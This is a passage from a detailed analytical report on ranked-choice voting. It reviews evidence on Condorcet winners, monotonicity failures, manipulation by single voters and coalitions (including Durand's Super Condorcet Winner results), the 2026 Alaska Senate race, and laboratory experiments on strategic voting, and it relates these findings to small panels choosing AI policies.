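Majority cycles are rare abroad too. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in all 328 Australian elections they examined and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. But they found one in only 73.6 percent of 22,309 polls from a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. With so few ballots, two options can easily tie head to head, and a tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even if there is no cycle. A small panel choosing among many draft policies for an AI system would resemble these polls more than a state election, so the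 results from public elections may not apply to it.

The largest test for monotonicity failures also uses Scottish ballots. Scottish councils use the single transferable vote, which fills several seats from one ranked ballot and works like RCV when there is only one seat. McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, searched 1,079 of these elections for four kinds of anomaly and found at least one in 62, or 5.7 percent. Each kind appeared in roughly 1 to 4 percent of elections. Only 30 of the elections had a single winner, and one of the four kinds can't occur in those, because it requires a candidate who would win if there were only one seat to lose when there are more.

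McCune and Wilson asked how often RCV elects the candidate who is weakest by some other measure. They ran each election until three candidates remained and filled in incomplete ballots by copying the pattern of complete ballots with the same first choice. Scottish parties often run several candidates for the same council, so McCune and Wilson kept only each party's strongest candidate to make those elections more like single-winner races.

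| Elections | Number | RCV winner has the lowest Borda score | RCV winner has the most last places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 325 | 1 (0.3%) | 19 (5.8%) |
| Scotland, one candidate per party | 1,128 | 16 (1.4%) | 38 (3.4%) |
| United States | 401 | 1 (0.2%) | 11 (2.7%) |

The candidate ranked last by the most voters isn't necessarily a bad winner, since a majority may have ranked that same candidate first. The Borda measure is better evidence of weakness, and by that measure RCV rarely elects a weak candidate.

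The treatment of incomplete ballots can change which candidate scores highest, as in the Minneapolis election. If candidates whom a voter leaves out get no Borda points, Arab has the highest score of the last three and Worlobah the lowest. If they get one point each, as if the voter had ranked them second, the order reverses. The two methods differ only in how they score ballots that rank just one of the three.

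### Close three-way races

RCV had little opportunity to fail in most of these elections because they had two strong candidates and several weak ones, and the order in which weak candidates drop out seldom affects the result. McCune and Graham-Squire cite an earlier study of California elections and the Burlington race that found one monotonicity failure, in which the winner would have lost if some voters had ranked that candidate higher. That is 0.7 percent of the 135 elections in the study, 2.7 percent of the 37 that went past the first round, and 7.7 percent of the 13 that were competitive three-candidate races. They also cite an estimate, from data without complete rankings, that monotonicity fails in 33 percent of extremely close elections.

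All these percentages could be correct. A city that wants to know how often RCV will fail over many years should look at the rate for all elections. Someone facing a close race between three strong candidates should use the rate for such races, which is much higher but is based on very few cases.

Close races also expose RCV to the *reinforcement paradox*, in which a candidate wins in each of two groups of voters but loses the combined count. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (McCune and Wilson, 2025) illustrates it with a 2022 Alaska Senate race. Cathy Giessel had 5,653 first-choice votes, Roger Holland 5,535 and Roselynn Cacy 5,521. RCV eliminated Cacy, and Giessel beat Holland by 7,883 to 5,953.

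Yet we can divide the ballots into two groups so that Holland wins both. In one group Cacy drops out first and Holland beats Giessel, while in the other Giessel drops out first and Holland beats Cacy. With a different division, Cacy wins both groups. This never happens with plurality or Borda, because they just add up points.

This is a weak objection to the result, since the groups need not correspond to real districts or communities, but it does affect how votes are counted. Officials can find a plurality winner by adding up the totals from each polling place, whereas under RCV they have to collect the full rankings from every polling place before they can name a winner.

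### Alaska in 2026: two candidates named Dan Sullivan

*Strategic nomination* means putting a candidate on the ballot to change which of the others wins, as Tideman did when he nominated his rival's best friend for class treasurer. In 2026 Alaskans argued over whether someone had done this in a US Senate race. Dan Sullivan, the Republican incumbent, faced Mary Peltola, the Democrat who had won the 2022 House election. Dan J. Sullivan, a retired teacher from Petersburg, also entered as a Republican.

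Alaska's Division of Elections disqualified the second Sullivan after deciding that his candidacy was an attempt to confuse voters, but a state judge overruled it (Ruskin 2026, *Judge puts 2nd Dan Sullivan back on ballot*). On June 29 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously kept him on the primary ballot (Winger 2026, *Alaska Supreme Court Unanimously Keeps Dan J. Sullivan on Primary Ballot*). The *New York Times* later reported that Peltola's campaign had recruited spoiler candidates, including him. He, Peltola and the Democrats' Senate campaign committee deny this, and state and federal criminal investigations continue (Alaska Beacon 2026, *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results*).

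The tactic could work in either stage of Alaska's system. In the primary, each voter picks one candidate from a single list and the top four advance, so two candidates with the same name can split the vote as they would under plurality. But a senator with strong support can lose many votes and still finish in the top four. The primary is much more vulnerable to decoys who aim only to reach the general election. Percival reports critics' complaint that little-known candidates can advance with minimal support.

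In the general election, RCV protects the senator from vote splitting if his supporters rank both Sullivans, because the namesake's ballots transfer to him. It doesn't help if a supporter mistakenly ranks only the namesake, because that ballot is exhausted when the namesake is eliminated. The Justice Department went to court to block certification of the result, seeking an investigation into whether the senator had lost votes through such mistakes, but later dropped the attempt.

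The certified result didn't test that protection, because Peltola won 50.14 percent of first choices and officials never needed the lower rankings. Gooding (2026), in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*, gives Peltola 144,486 votes, Senator Sullivan 131,965 and the second Sullivan 4,765. The lower rankings could not have changed the winner anyway, because all the candidates other than Peltola and the senator had about 11,700 votes in total, less than her lead of 12,521.

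The winner of the governor's race also had a majority of first choices. The rankings did matter in House District 30, where Doug Massie beat the incumbent, Kevin McCabe, by three votes after the ranked count. McCabe asked for a recount.

In the same election, voters rejected a repeal of the system by 18,655 votes, according to the unofficial count of November 13. They had first approved the system in 2020 and narrowly rejected an earlier repeal in 2024 (Lopez, 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*). The vote reflects the system's popularity, not how well it counts ballots, and the repeal measure would also have ended disclosure rules for political donations.

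A decoy candidate appears in the ballot records, but the opposite tactic, persuading a candidate to stay out, leaves no trace there. If Palin had stayed out of the 2022 special election to avoid hurting Begich, the ballots would show him beating Peltola in an ordinary two-way race, and nobody would count it as a failure the parties had avoided. Ballot studies therefore measure how RCV performs with the candidates who ran, and other potential candidates may have stayed out because they expected to be spoilers.

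## Models and computation: how easily ranked-choice voting can be manipulated

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that a voter can sometimes gain by lying, but a rule may still be safe in practice if such cases are rare or voters can't work out which lie to tell. Ballot records can't show whether a rule is safe, because voters may already have voted strategically. Computer scientists have therefore studied how hard it is to find a useful false ballot, and mathematicians have used models of voters to estimate how often one exists.

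### How hard it is to find a winning lie

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989) that computational difficulty might protect elections from strategic voting. If a computer needed centuries to find a false ballot that would help a voter, the voter might as well vote honestly.

Plurality and Borda lack this protection, as Bartholdi notes in *Voting and social choice*. Suppose a voter in a Borda election knows all the other ballots and wants A to win. If any ballot can elect A, the voter can do it by ranking A first and then the other options from fewest to most points on the other ballots.

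RCV has no known shortcut of this kind. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that it is NP-hard to decide whether one voter can make a chosen option win under RCV, even if the voter knows every other ballot. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

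This protection is weaker than it sounds. It depends on having many options, because with three options there are only six possible ballots, and with five there are 120, so a computer can try them all. NP-hardness also describes only the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard even if nearly all the cases that come up in practice are easy.

Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, tested how hard it is to compute a manipulation in typical elections. The paper's search program builds on an earlier method by Vincent Conitzer, Tuomas Sandholm and Jérôme Lang. In any round of an RCV count, one extra ballot can change which option is eliminated only by saving the one that would otherwise be eliminated. The program therefore considers two possibilities in each round, saving that option or letting it be eliminated. A ballot that saves an option stays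 with that option until it is eliminated, so the voter has no choice to make in the following round. The number of cases to search for *m* options is at most the number for *m* − 1 plus the number for *m* − 2. The Fibonacci numbers follow the same pattern and grow by about 62 percent at each step. For 128 options, the worst case is a search of more than 10²⁶ cases.

In Walsh's tests on random ballots, each extra option increased the computation by only about 0.8 percent. With 128 voters and 128 options, the program took about three minutes on average to find a winning ballot or prove that none existed. Results were similar for real rankings, including those that ten teams of scientists made of possible trajectories for a NASA spacecraft. Cases with many voters and many options took longest, but a single ballot hardly ever changes the result in such cases. The difficulty of the computation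 therefore does little to stop anyone who has a computer and knows the other ballots.

Walsh also let groups of voters submit identical false ballots, in elections with as many options as honest voters. A group about as large as the square root of the number of honest voters could elect a randomly chosen option about half the time. If that pattern holds for 10,000 honest voters, a group of about 100 could do the same. But the honest ballots were random, which leaves the options almost tied, and real elections are usually less balanced. In Alaska in 2022, 2,582 of Palin's supporters would have had to switch to Begich to elect him, which is about six times the square root of the number of voters.

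### How often a single voter can gain

Several theorems quantify the Gibbard–Satterthwaite result. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) considers *n* voters who each pick one of the six rankings of three options at random. Its result covers any rule whose outcome would have to change on at least a fraction ε of the possible combinations of ballots before the rule became a dictatorship or had only two possible winners. Under such a rule, if a randomly chosen voter's ballot is replaced with a random ranking, that voter gains with probability at least Cε⁶/*n*, where C is a constant. For rules that treat all options alike, the bound is C′ε²/*n*. C is extremely small, but C′ is reasonable.

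The proof uses Arrow's theorem. If misreporting a ranking at random rarely helps a voter, then the choice between A and B rarely depends on where voters rank C, so the rule comes close to satisfying IIA. We can use such a rule to construct a second one that satisfies IIA exactly, compares every pair of options and seldom produces a cycle. Results by Mossel and Keller imply that this second rule is close to a dictatorship or nearly always ranks one particular option at the top or bottom. The original rule is therefore close to a dictatorship or to a rule with only two possible winners.

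The bound falls as the electorate grows because one vote rarely decides a large election. Under plurality with *n* voters, the share of profiles in which a single voter can gain by voting strategically is on the order of 1/√*n*, or roughly one in a thousand with a million voters.

Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extended the result to any number of options and to rules that favor some options over others. If the rule's outcome would have to change on at least a fraction ε of profiles to make it strategyproof, then the chance that some voter can gain in a random profile of *n* voters and *k* options is at least

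ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ × *n*⁶⁷ × *k*¹⁶⁶).

For ten voters, three options and ε = 0.1, the new bound is about one in 10²⁰⁰. The original theorem gives a much stronger bound here, because it guarantees at least one manipulable profile out of only about 60 million, making the chance at least one in 60 million. The new bound becomes the stronger of the two only at around 400 voters. Mossel and Rácz say that their figures are not tight and that they did not try to improve them. They show that the chance shrinks no faster than a fixed power of *n* and *k*, whereas the original theorem allows it to shrink exponentially.

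The theorem also weakens the argument that computational difficulty protects elections from manipulation. If a randomly chosen voter randomly reorders four neighboring options in their ranking, the probability that they benefit has the same kind of lower bound, so a computer can find some opportunities for manipulation without a clever algorithm. But Friedgut and colleagues point out that real voters don't choose rankings at random. The opportunities could also be limited to a small minority of voters, with most unable to gain by lying.

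Single votes matter most in small groups. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks to cast strategic ballots in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's preferences and partial information about everyone else's, such as first-choice totals, head-to-head margins or who would win an honest vote.

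The networks learned to profit from lying under Borda but had much less success under RCV, even though a voter who knew all the ballots could often have gained by lying. On a small panel, RCV's resistance to manipulation therefore depends on members not knowing exactly how the others will vote. Overall, maximin and Split Cycle were the most resistant of the eight rules. Split Cycle is a Condorcet rule that resolves each majority cycle by discarding its narrowest win.

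### A model of coalitions

In a large election, voters can gain much more by acting together than alone. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, used a simple model to compare how well different rules resist such coordinated manipulation. The model has *m* options and a *reference ranking*, which puts option 1 first, option 2 second and so on. Each voter independently holds the reference ranking with probability θ (theta) and otherwise holds a ranking picked at random. A higher θ gives option 1 a bigger advantage.

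A profile counts as manipulable if the voters who prefer some other option to the honest winner could elect it by changing their ballots together while everyone else votes honestly. Most rules have a threshold value of θ. As the electorate grows, the chance that a coalition can succeed approaches 1 below the threshold and 0 above it.

Plurality's threshold takes only a few lines to derive. In a large electorate, the share of voters with each ranking is very close to its expected value. Option 1 gets first choices from everyone who holds the reference ranking and from one in *m* of the rest, which gives it θ + (1 − θ)/*m* of the vote. Voters who prefer some other option, say option 2, to option 1 are half of those with random rankings, or (1 − θ)/2. None of them ranks option 1 first, so they can't reduce its total, but they can all vote for option 2. They succeed if

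(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/*m*,

which simplifies to θ < (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2). With five options, the threshold is 3/13, or about 23 percent. At θ = 0.2, option 1 has 36 percent of the vote and the coalition has 40 percent, so the coalition wins. At θ = 0.25, option 1 has 40 percent and the coalition has only 37.5 percent.

In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) worked out the thresholds for the other standard ranked rules. A low threshold is better because even a small advantage for the leading option is then enough to protect the result from manipulation.

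| Rule | 3 options | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCV | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runoff between the top two | 0 | 1/11 (9%) | 7/47 (15%) |
| Maximin (also ranked pairs, Schulze and Young) | 1/7 (14%) | 1/7 (14%) | 1/7 (14%) |
| Kemeny (also Baldwin, Nanson and Dodgson) | 1/7 (14%) | 1/5 (20%) | 8/35 (23%) |
| Plurality | 1/7 (14%) | 3/13 (23%) | 2/7 (29%) |
| Black (Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise Borda) | 1/4 (25%) | 1/4 (25%) | 1/4 (25%) |
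| Borda | 1/4 (25%) | 1/2 (50%) | 8/11 (73%) |
| Antiplurality | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rules listed with maximin and Kemeny all elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, and differ in how they handle majority cycles.

Borda does badly because it adds up an option's votes from all its head-to-head contests, so a coalition gains a lot by burying the leading option. Suppose everyone who prefers option 2 to option 1 ranks option 2 first and option 1 last. Option 1 still beats option 2 head to head by a margin of θ, but against each of the other *m* − 2 options, option 2 gets (1 − θ)/3 more of the vote than option 1. Option 2 overtakes option 1 if (*m* − 2)(1 − θ)/3 exceeds θ. Each additional option gives the coalition another contest in which to gain votes, so the largest margin it can overturn rises toward 1.

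Under maximin, the same burying of option 1 helps the coalition much less, because only an option's worst contest counts. Option 1's worst result after the burying is (1 − θ)/3 + θ of the vote, while option 2's is the (1 − θ)/2 it gets against option 1. The coalition succeeds only if θ is below 1/7, however many options there are.

These results apply to large electorates. The further θ is from the threshold, the fewer voters the prediction needs to be accurate. Halving the distance requires about four times as many voters for the same guarantee, so a small panel with a slight favorite could well be manipulable under RCV.

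### Super Condorcet Winners

RCV's threshold is zero because of what Durand calls a *Super Condorcet Winner*, an option that gets more than an average share of first choices in every subset of two or more options that includes it. Against any one other option, it must get more than half of the first choices, which makes it a Condorcet winner. Against any two others, it must get more than a third, and so on up to the full list.

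A Super Condorcet Winner always wins under RCV, and no coalition can stop it. Suppose W is a Super Condorcet Winner and a coalition wants to elect X instead. X has to survive every round, so it is still present in any round where W might be eliminated. Everyone whose honest top choice among the remaining options is W prefers W to X, so they are not in the coalition and their votes stay with W. W therefore has more than the average number of votes in every round, which means it never has the fewest and is never eliminated.

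In an example adapted from Durand, eleven people vote on how an assistant should handle a borderline request:

- five rank comply, warn, refuse;
- four rank warn, refuse, comply;
- two rank refuse, warn, comply.

Warn has four of the eleven first choices, just over a third, and beats comply by six to five and refuse by nine to two, so it is a Super Condorcet Winner. RCV eliminates refuse and elects warn. The five comply supporters could prevent this only by getting warn eliminated in the first round, since warn beats comply in the last. Comply and refuse would each need at least four votes even to tie with warn, which would bring the total to twelve when there are only eleven voters.

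The earlier nine-ballot profile has no such protection. Warn is the Condorcet winner there too, but only two of the nine voters rank it first, and RCV elects refuse. If two of the four voters who rank comply first put warn first instead, comply is eliminated and warn wins.

In Durand's model, option 1 gets θ + (1 − θ)/*k* of the first choices in any subset of *k* options, which is more than 1/*k* whenever θ is above zero. In a large electorate, option 1 is therefore almost certain to be a Super Condorcet Winner.

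Some variants of RCV have the same protection. One elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the RCV count. It would have elected Begich in Alaska, and its threshold is also zero, so a rule can resist coalitions without passing over Condorcet winners. However, it gives up RCV's later-no-harm guarantee, as any Condorcet rule must.

### When no option has an advantage

de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, studied the case where θ is zero and all rankings are equally likely. They proved that in a large electorate of this kind, a coalition can almost always manipulate RCV unless there is a Super Condorcet Winner.

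The options are then so close to tied that a relatively small group can control the order of elimination. If the honest winner's share of the vote is not above average within some subset of the options, the group first shifts its votes to eliminate every option outside that subset. It then spreads its votes among the other remaining options so that each one passes the honest winner.

The chance that a coalition can manipulate RCV in this model rises quickly with the number of options:

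| Options | Chance that RCV is manipulable |
|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9% |
| 5 | 49.9% |
| 10 | 88.0% |
| 14 | 96.2% |

Other rules are even easier to manipulate. Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush showed in 1996 that for plurality, Borda and maximin, the chance approaches 100 percent with three or more options, and de Panafieu and colleagues proved the same for a top-two runoff with four or more. RCV is more resistant than these rules even in a perfectly balanced electorate, but with ten or more options the difference matters little in practice. A group choosing among a dozen similar drafts, with no clear favorite, can't expect RCV to give much protection against manipulation.

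### Tests on movie ratings and elections

Durand tested the model's predictions on two datasets, one from Netflix users' star ratings, with movies as the candidates, and the other from 162 American RCV elections collected by FairVote. Both cover contests with 3 to 11 candidates and at least 1,000 voters. Users often gave two movies the same rating, and many voters ranked only some of the candidates, so Durand ordered the tied movies and unranked candidates at random. Repeating this several times for each contest produced 11,215 Netflix profiles and 10,044 election profiles.

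| | Netflix ratings | FairVote elections |
|---|---|---|
| Has a Condorcet winner | 99.3% | 99.98% |
| Has a Super Condorcet Winner | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| No coalition can manipulate RCV | 95.9% | 96.3% |

Super Condorcet Winners therefore account for nearly all of RCV's resistance to manipulation in these data. In the Netflix profiles, RCV was manipulable less than 12 percent of the time for every number of candidates.

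The model also predicted how the rules would compare. With five candidates, the order of their thresholds closely matched the order of their manipulation rates in both datasets, with two exceptions among less familiar rules. Maximin and the three rules that share its threshold had rates within half a percentage point of one another in contests with five or more candidates. The model doesn't predict the rates themselves, which were much lower in the elections than in the movie ratings.

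The election sample is also smaller than it looks. The 10,044 profiles are 62 versions of each of 162 elections, so they provide little evidence about kinds of election missing from the original set. A failure rate of 3.7 percent corresponds to about six of the 162 elections.

### Why failing monotonicity doesn't make RCV easy to manipulate

RCV resists manipulation well even though ranking the winner higher can make it lose. Coalitions can manipulate Borda and maximin more often, although neither has this defect. A rule violates monotonicity if ranking the winner higher can ever make it lose, whereas its manipulation rate depends on how many profiles offer any opportunity to manipulate it.

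RCV's monotonicity failures happen only in profiles without a Super Condorcet Winner. Neither ranking such a winner higher nor ranking a losing candidate lower can reduce the winner's first choices in any subset of candidates, so it remains a Super Condorcet Winner and still wins. Monotonicity failures and coalitional manipulation can therefore occur only in the same small group of profiles, mainly close contests between three or more strong candidates.

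Borda's weakness is less strange but much more common. Burying a rival, which means moving it to the bottom of a ballot, always takes points away from it. Under RCV, burying a rival has no effect while the voter's higher choices are still in the race. A coalition has to change the order of elimination instead, and a rival with above-average support in every round will survive whatever the coalition does.

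### What the models leave out

Durand's model assumes that the option with the broadest support also has the most first choices. This is true of most elections in the FairVote data, but not of a center squeeze, where the Condorcet winner is many people's second choice and few people's first. Single-peaked preferences can easily produce a center squeeze, as they do in the nine-ballot profile, where the options run from permissive to cautious. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) compared 22 voting systems in simulations and found RCV and its variants generally the most resistant, but this did not seem to hold when preferences were single-peaked. RCV's advantage is therefore least certain for questions about how cautious to be.

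Filling in short ballots at random also creates preferences that voters may not have. In Alaska's 2022 election, this method would divide the people who listed only Palin about equally between Begich and Peltola, although 90 percent of her supporters who listed a second choice chose Begich. Random completion can also add voters who had no preference between the two options to a coalition.

The manipulation rates also assume that everyone who would benefit joins the coalition, knows all the other ballots and votes exactly as planned. Such coordination is easier to imagine under plurality, where the whole coalition votes for one option, than under RCV, where members may have to split their votes in precise proportions. De Panafieu and colleagues think the rate is better understood as a measure of regret, meaning how often a group of honest voters could look back and see that different ballots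 would have got them a result they all preferred.

Finally, the other voters never respond. In the plurality example with θ = 0.2, 40 percent of voters defeat option 1 by uniting behind option 2. But the other 60 percent prefer option 1 to option 2, so if they saw the plan coming, they could all vote for option 1 and win. A coalition trying to elect the Condorcet winner is harder to stop this way. In Alaska, Peltola's supporters would have lost a direct contest with Begich even if they had all known what Palin's supporters were planning.

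## Surveys and laboratory elections: whether voters act on the incentive

Durand measured how often a coalition could overturn an honest result if it knew every ballot and coordinated perfectly. Real voters have only a rough idea of how others will vote, and many never consider a dishonest ballot. Researchers have studied how much this matters by estimating what ordinary voters could gain from voting strategically, and by paying people to vote in laboratory elections.

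### What a voter can expect to gain

Eggers and Nowacki (2024), in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, summarize their *Journal of Politics* article. They used 160 election surveys covering about 220,000 voters. For each voter, they compared the sincere ballot with the ballot that had the highest expected utility given what the voter believed about the likely result. They measure a rule's susceptibility to strategic voting by the average difference in expected utility between the two ballots. They varied how precisely voters could predict the result and how many of the other voters were strategic.

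Voters can benefit from compromise voting under RCV as well as under plurality. A voter who prefers A to B and B to C may gain by ranking B first if A and B are equally likely to reach the last round but only B could beat C there. Palin's supporters were in roughly this position in Alaska, with Begich as B and Peltola as C.

When voters could predict the result fairly precisely and few others were strategic, the average gain from strategic voting was about five times higher under plurality than under RCV. With precise predictions and sincere opponents, the share of voters who could gain was higher under RCV on average, so each of them must typically have gained much less than under plurality.

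The gap between the rules grew when predictions were vaguer and more of the other voters were strategic. Under plurality, each supporter who leaves a third-placed candidate gives the rest more reason to leave, whereas under RCV the opportunities for strategic voting tended to disappear as others became strategic. In Alaska, for instance, once enough of Palin's supporters had switched to Begich to elect him, the rest would have had no reason to switch.

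*The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an instant runoff voting election* is compatible with that finding, though it seems to point the other way. In its simulations, a voter has a similar chance of casting the deciding vote under either rule, which suggests that the two rules may offer similar opportunities for strategy. But a deciding vote can be sincere, and a voter whose sincere ballot already tips the result the way they want has no reason to change it.

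### Paid elections with five candidates

Survey data can show who has a reason to vote strategically, but not who would notice that reason. Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2009), in *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, tested whether voters notice it with 734 participants in Lille, Montreal and Paris. Five candidates stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each participant received a position on the line and a payoff of 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance between that position and the winner's. Someone at 11 would earn 19 if the centrist at 10 won, but 10 if the candidate at 1 won.

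Participants voted in groups of 21 or about 63, four times in a row under each rule. They saw the results after each election but could not talk to one another. One randomly chosen election determined everyone's pay.

The researchers compared the votes with several models. A sincere voter picks the nearest candidate. A strategic voter picks the candidate with the highest expected payoff, having correctly anticipated everyone else's vote apart from a small chance that one person makes a mistake. A voter who follows a rule of thumb picks the nearest of the two or three leading candidates. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted a vote under plurality, in cases where it made a single prediction:

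| Model | First election | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 69% | 55% | 49% | 45% |
| Strategic | – | 64% | 75% | 87% |
| Nearest of the top two | – | 61% | 75% | 80% |
| Nearest of the top three | – | 71% | 69% | 67% |

Participants learned to vote strategically within four elections. The 87 percent figure covers only 263 votes, because the strategic model often makes no prediction when one candidate is far ahead. The simpler top-two rule covers nearly everyone and performs almost as well.

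The strategic model predicted votes poorly in the first round of two-round elections, where the reasoning is harder. A participant at position 7, for example, would earn 19 if the moderate at 6 won, 17 if the centrist won and 13 if the moderate at 14 won. The centrist would win any runoff, while a runoff between the two moderates would be a toss-up worth 16 on average. The participant should therefore vote for the centrist, but 80 percent of participants at 7 or at 13, the mirror-image position, voted for the nearer moderate. The top-three rule of thumb predicted first-round votes best.

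Six sessions also used approval voting. A strategic voter under this rule approves everyone they prefer to the leading candidate, and approves the leader too if they prefer it to the runner-up. This strategy correctly predicted about 87 percent of the decisions on whether to approve a candidate.

### Why the laboratory could not settle RCV strategy

Four sessions used RCV, but Blais and colleagues did not calculate the best strategic ballot for them. With five candidates, a voter can choose from 120 complete rankings and needs to predict everyone else's full ranking to work out the order in which candidates are eliminated. Participants watched the count, but it showed only part of those rankings. The researchers also knew of no published method for finding the best strategic ballot with five candidates.

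Blais and colleagues instead counted how often a ballot ranked a worse candidate above a better one. This happened in 300 of 2,986 pairs, or 10 percent (the paper prints 9 percent), and they concluded that sincere voting describes RCV well. That conclusion is too strong, because ranking five candidates involves ten pairs, so 10 percent is about one reversed pair per ballot. Most participants could have been completely honest while a few scrambled their rankings, or nearly everyone could have swapped two candidates.

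The election results show more clearly that participants missed opportunities. The centrist, who was the Condorcet winner, won 45 of 92 plurality elections, 51 of 92 two-round elections and 19 of 24 approval elections, but none of the 16 RCV elections. This was the center squeeze seen in Alaska. If the two extreme candidates drop out first, each moderate has the first choices of at least eight of the 21 voters, and the centrist has at most five.

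Whichever moderate won, 12 of the 21 participants would have earned more if the centrist had won instead. These 12 were a majority, so they could have elected the centrist by all ranking that candidate first, but they never did, even in the fourth election. However, they could not communicate and did not know before the count which moderate would win, so their failure does not show that a group able to plan together would also fail.

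### When voters know every other ballot

Campaigners for RCV often argue that people will vote honestly because the rule is too complicated to game. Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, tested this with 104 participants in Quebec City and Montreal. Each participant voted alongside three computerized voters, whose ballots the participant saw first. Participants earned 40 Canadian dollars if their first choice won, 30 for their second, 20 for their third and, in elections with four candidates, 10 for their last. They had to pass a test on each rule before using it.

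Every participant faced the same six sets of computer ballots under RCV and under the Borda count. The researchers chose sets in which the participant's ballot could affect the result. The table shows how participants voted the first time they saw each set; some ballots belong in more than one row.

| Type of ballot | RCV | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible ballot | 35.4% | 49.2% |
| Honest ranking | 20.0% | 18.6% |
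| Top two swapped, the rest honest | 38.5% | 28.0% |
| Closest match to the computers' ballots | 23.4% | 22.4% |

The complexity of RCV hindered strategic voting, but many participants still misreported their preferences by moving their second choice above their first. This is a sensible tactic under plurality when one's favorite is trailing, and they seem to have used it whether or not it helped. Dellis and Kröger note that one reversed pair per ballot, the average in the earlier experiment, would fit the same habit.

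In one set, two computers ranked B, A, C and the third ranked C, A, B. If the participant honestly ranks A, B, C, then A and C tie for last place. A drawing of lots gives A a one-in-four chance of winning overall, and B wins otherwise. The honest ballot is therefore worth $32.50 on average and never pays less than $30. Ranking B first guarantees that B wins and pays exactly $30. Only 25 percent of participants voted honestly, while 57 percent swapped A and B. (Some may simply have been copying the two computers that ranked B, A, C.)

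Under RCV, the honest ranking was a best possible ballot in three of the six sets, and the swapped ranking was a best possible ballot in the other three. Anyone who always cast the same one of these rankings would have been right half the time, which is better than participants did on average. Participants also cast the ballots that were best in one set 34.4 percent of the time in sets where those ballots were not best, almost as often as where they were. Much of their success under RCV was therefore probably luck. Under Borda, they cast such ballots 49.2 percent of the time where the ballots were best and 20.4 percent of the time where they were not.

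Participants then voted again on the same set. Of those who had found a best ballot the first time, 92 percent found one again under Borda but only 61 percent did under RCV. They would have earned more in the RCV elections by submitting the ballots they had used under Borda. But payoffs were more equal under RCV. Dellis and Kröger cite evidence that wealthy people are better at strategic voting, so a rule that is hard for everyone to exploit may be fairer.

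Simmons and Waterbury found something similar in a survey experiment on a US Senate race, published in *American Politics Research*. They compared RCV with plurality and concluded that RCV may reduce both sincere and strategic voting. RCV appeared to make people less certain how to choose, and some of them voted neither sincerely nor strategically. Swapping the top two candidates out of habit would produce votes like these, although a survey cannot establish voters' true preferences and beliefs as firmly as an experiment that assigns them.

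Voters who can't work out a strategic RCV ballot may not lose much in most public elections. *Simpler Than You Think* covers 106 single-winner contests and looks for the fewest extra ballots that would elect a losing candidate. Where that number was below 20 percent of the vote, the extra ballots always ranked the candidate first rather than helping a weaker rival survive. But this calculation only adds ballots, whereas Palin's supporters in 2022 would have had to change theirs.

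### Short ballots and moderate winners

Real ballots also differ from those in most models because many voters rank only one or two candidates. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz simulated elections using the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans, and found that Condorcet rules elect much more moderate winners than RCV. Their simulated voters all ranked every candidate and knew exactly where each one stood. McCune and colleagues examined how incomplete rankings affect the case for Condorcet rules.

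McCune and colleagues used the same survey to place 100,001 simulated voters per state on a liberal-to-conservative line of length 1. For each election they drew three or four voters at random as candidates, and voters ranked them from nearest to farthest. They ran 100,000 elections for each state and each version of the model, then measured how far the winners were from the median voter.

Besides a version with complete and accurate ballots, they tried several in which:

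- voters rank only candidates within a certain distance;
- voters shorten their ballots at random;
- voters stay home if no candidate is close to them;
- voters misjudge where the candidates stand.

A final version combined distance-based short ballots, abstention and misjudgment. The researchers set the short-ballot rules so that about a third of voters would list only one candidate, as in competitive American RCV elections.

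With complete ballots, four candidates and a polarized electorate, RCV winners in Alaska were on average 0.132 from the median voter, 36 percent farther than Condorcet winners, who averaged 0.097. The combined version reduced the gap between the two methods by about a third in Alaska and by three-quarters in Michigan. In Michigan, distance-based short ballots alone eliminated the gap.

The gap closed largely because Condorcet winners became less moderate. In Alaska elections with three candidates, their average distance from the median voter rose from 0.118 with complete ballots to 0.151 in the combined version. A centrist beats a conservative head to head with the help of liberals who rank the centrist second. If those liberals rank only the liberal candidate, their ballots don't count in that contest, and the centrist may lose.

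How much of the advantage disappears depends on why people stop ranking. Shortening ballots at random left more of the gap in place than shortening them by distance, and nobody knows which is closer to real behavior. The researchers point out that a voter at one extreme might still rank a distant candidate second to put an even more distant one last. The simulated candidates also never adjust their positions to win votes, and the voters never vote strategically. The result gives good reason to doubt that Condorcet rules would moderate American politics as much as the earlier simulations suggested. It is much less relevant to a panel that requires complete rankings, because misjudging the candidates' positions had little effect by itself in most states.

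### Small groups with time and information

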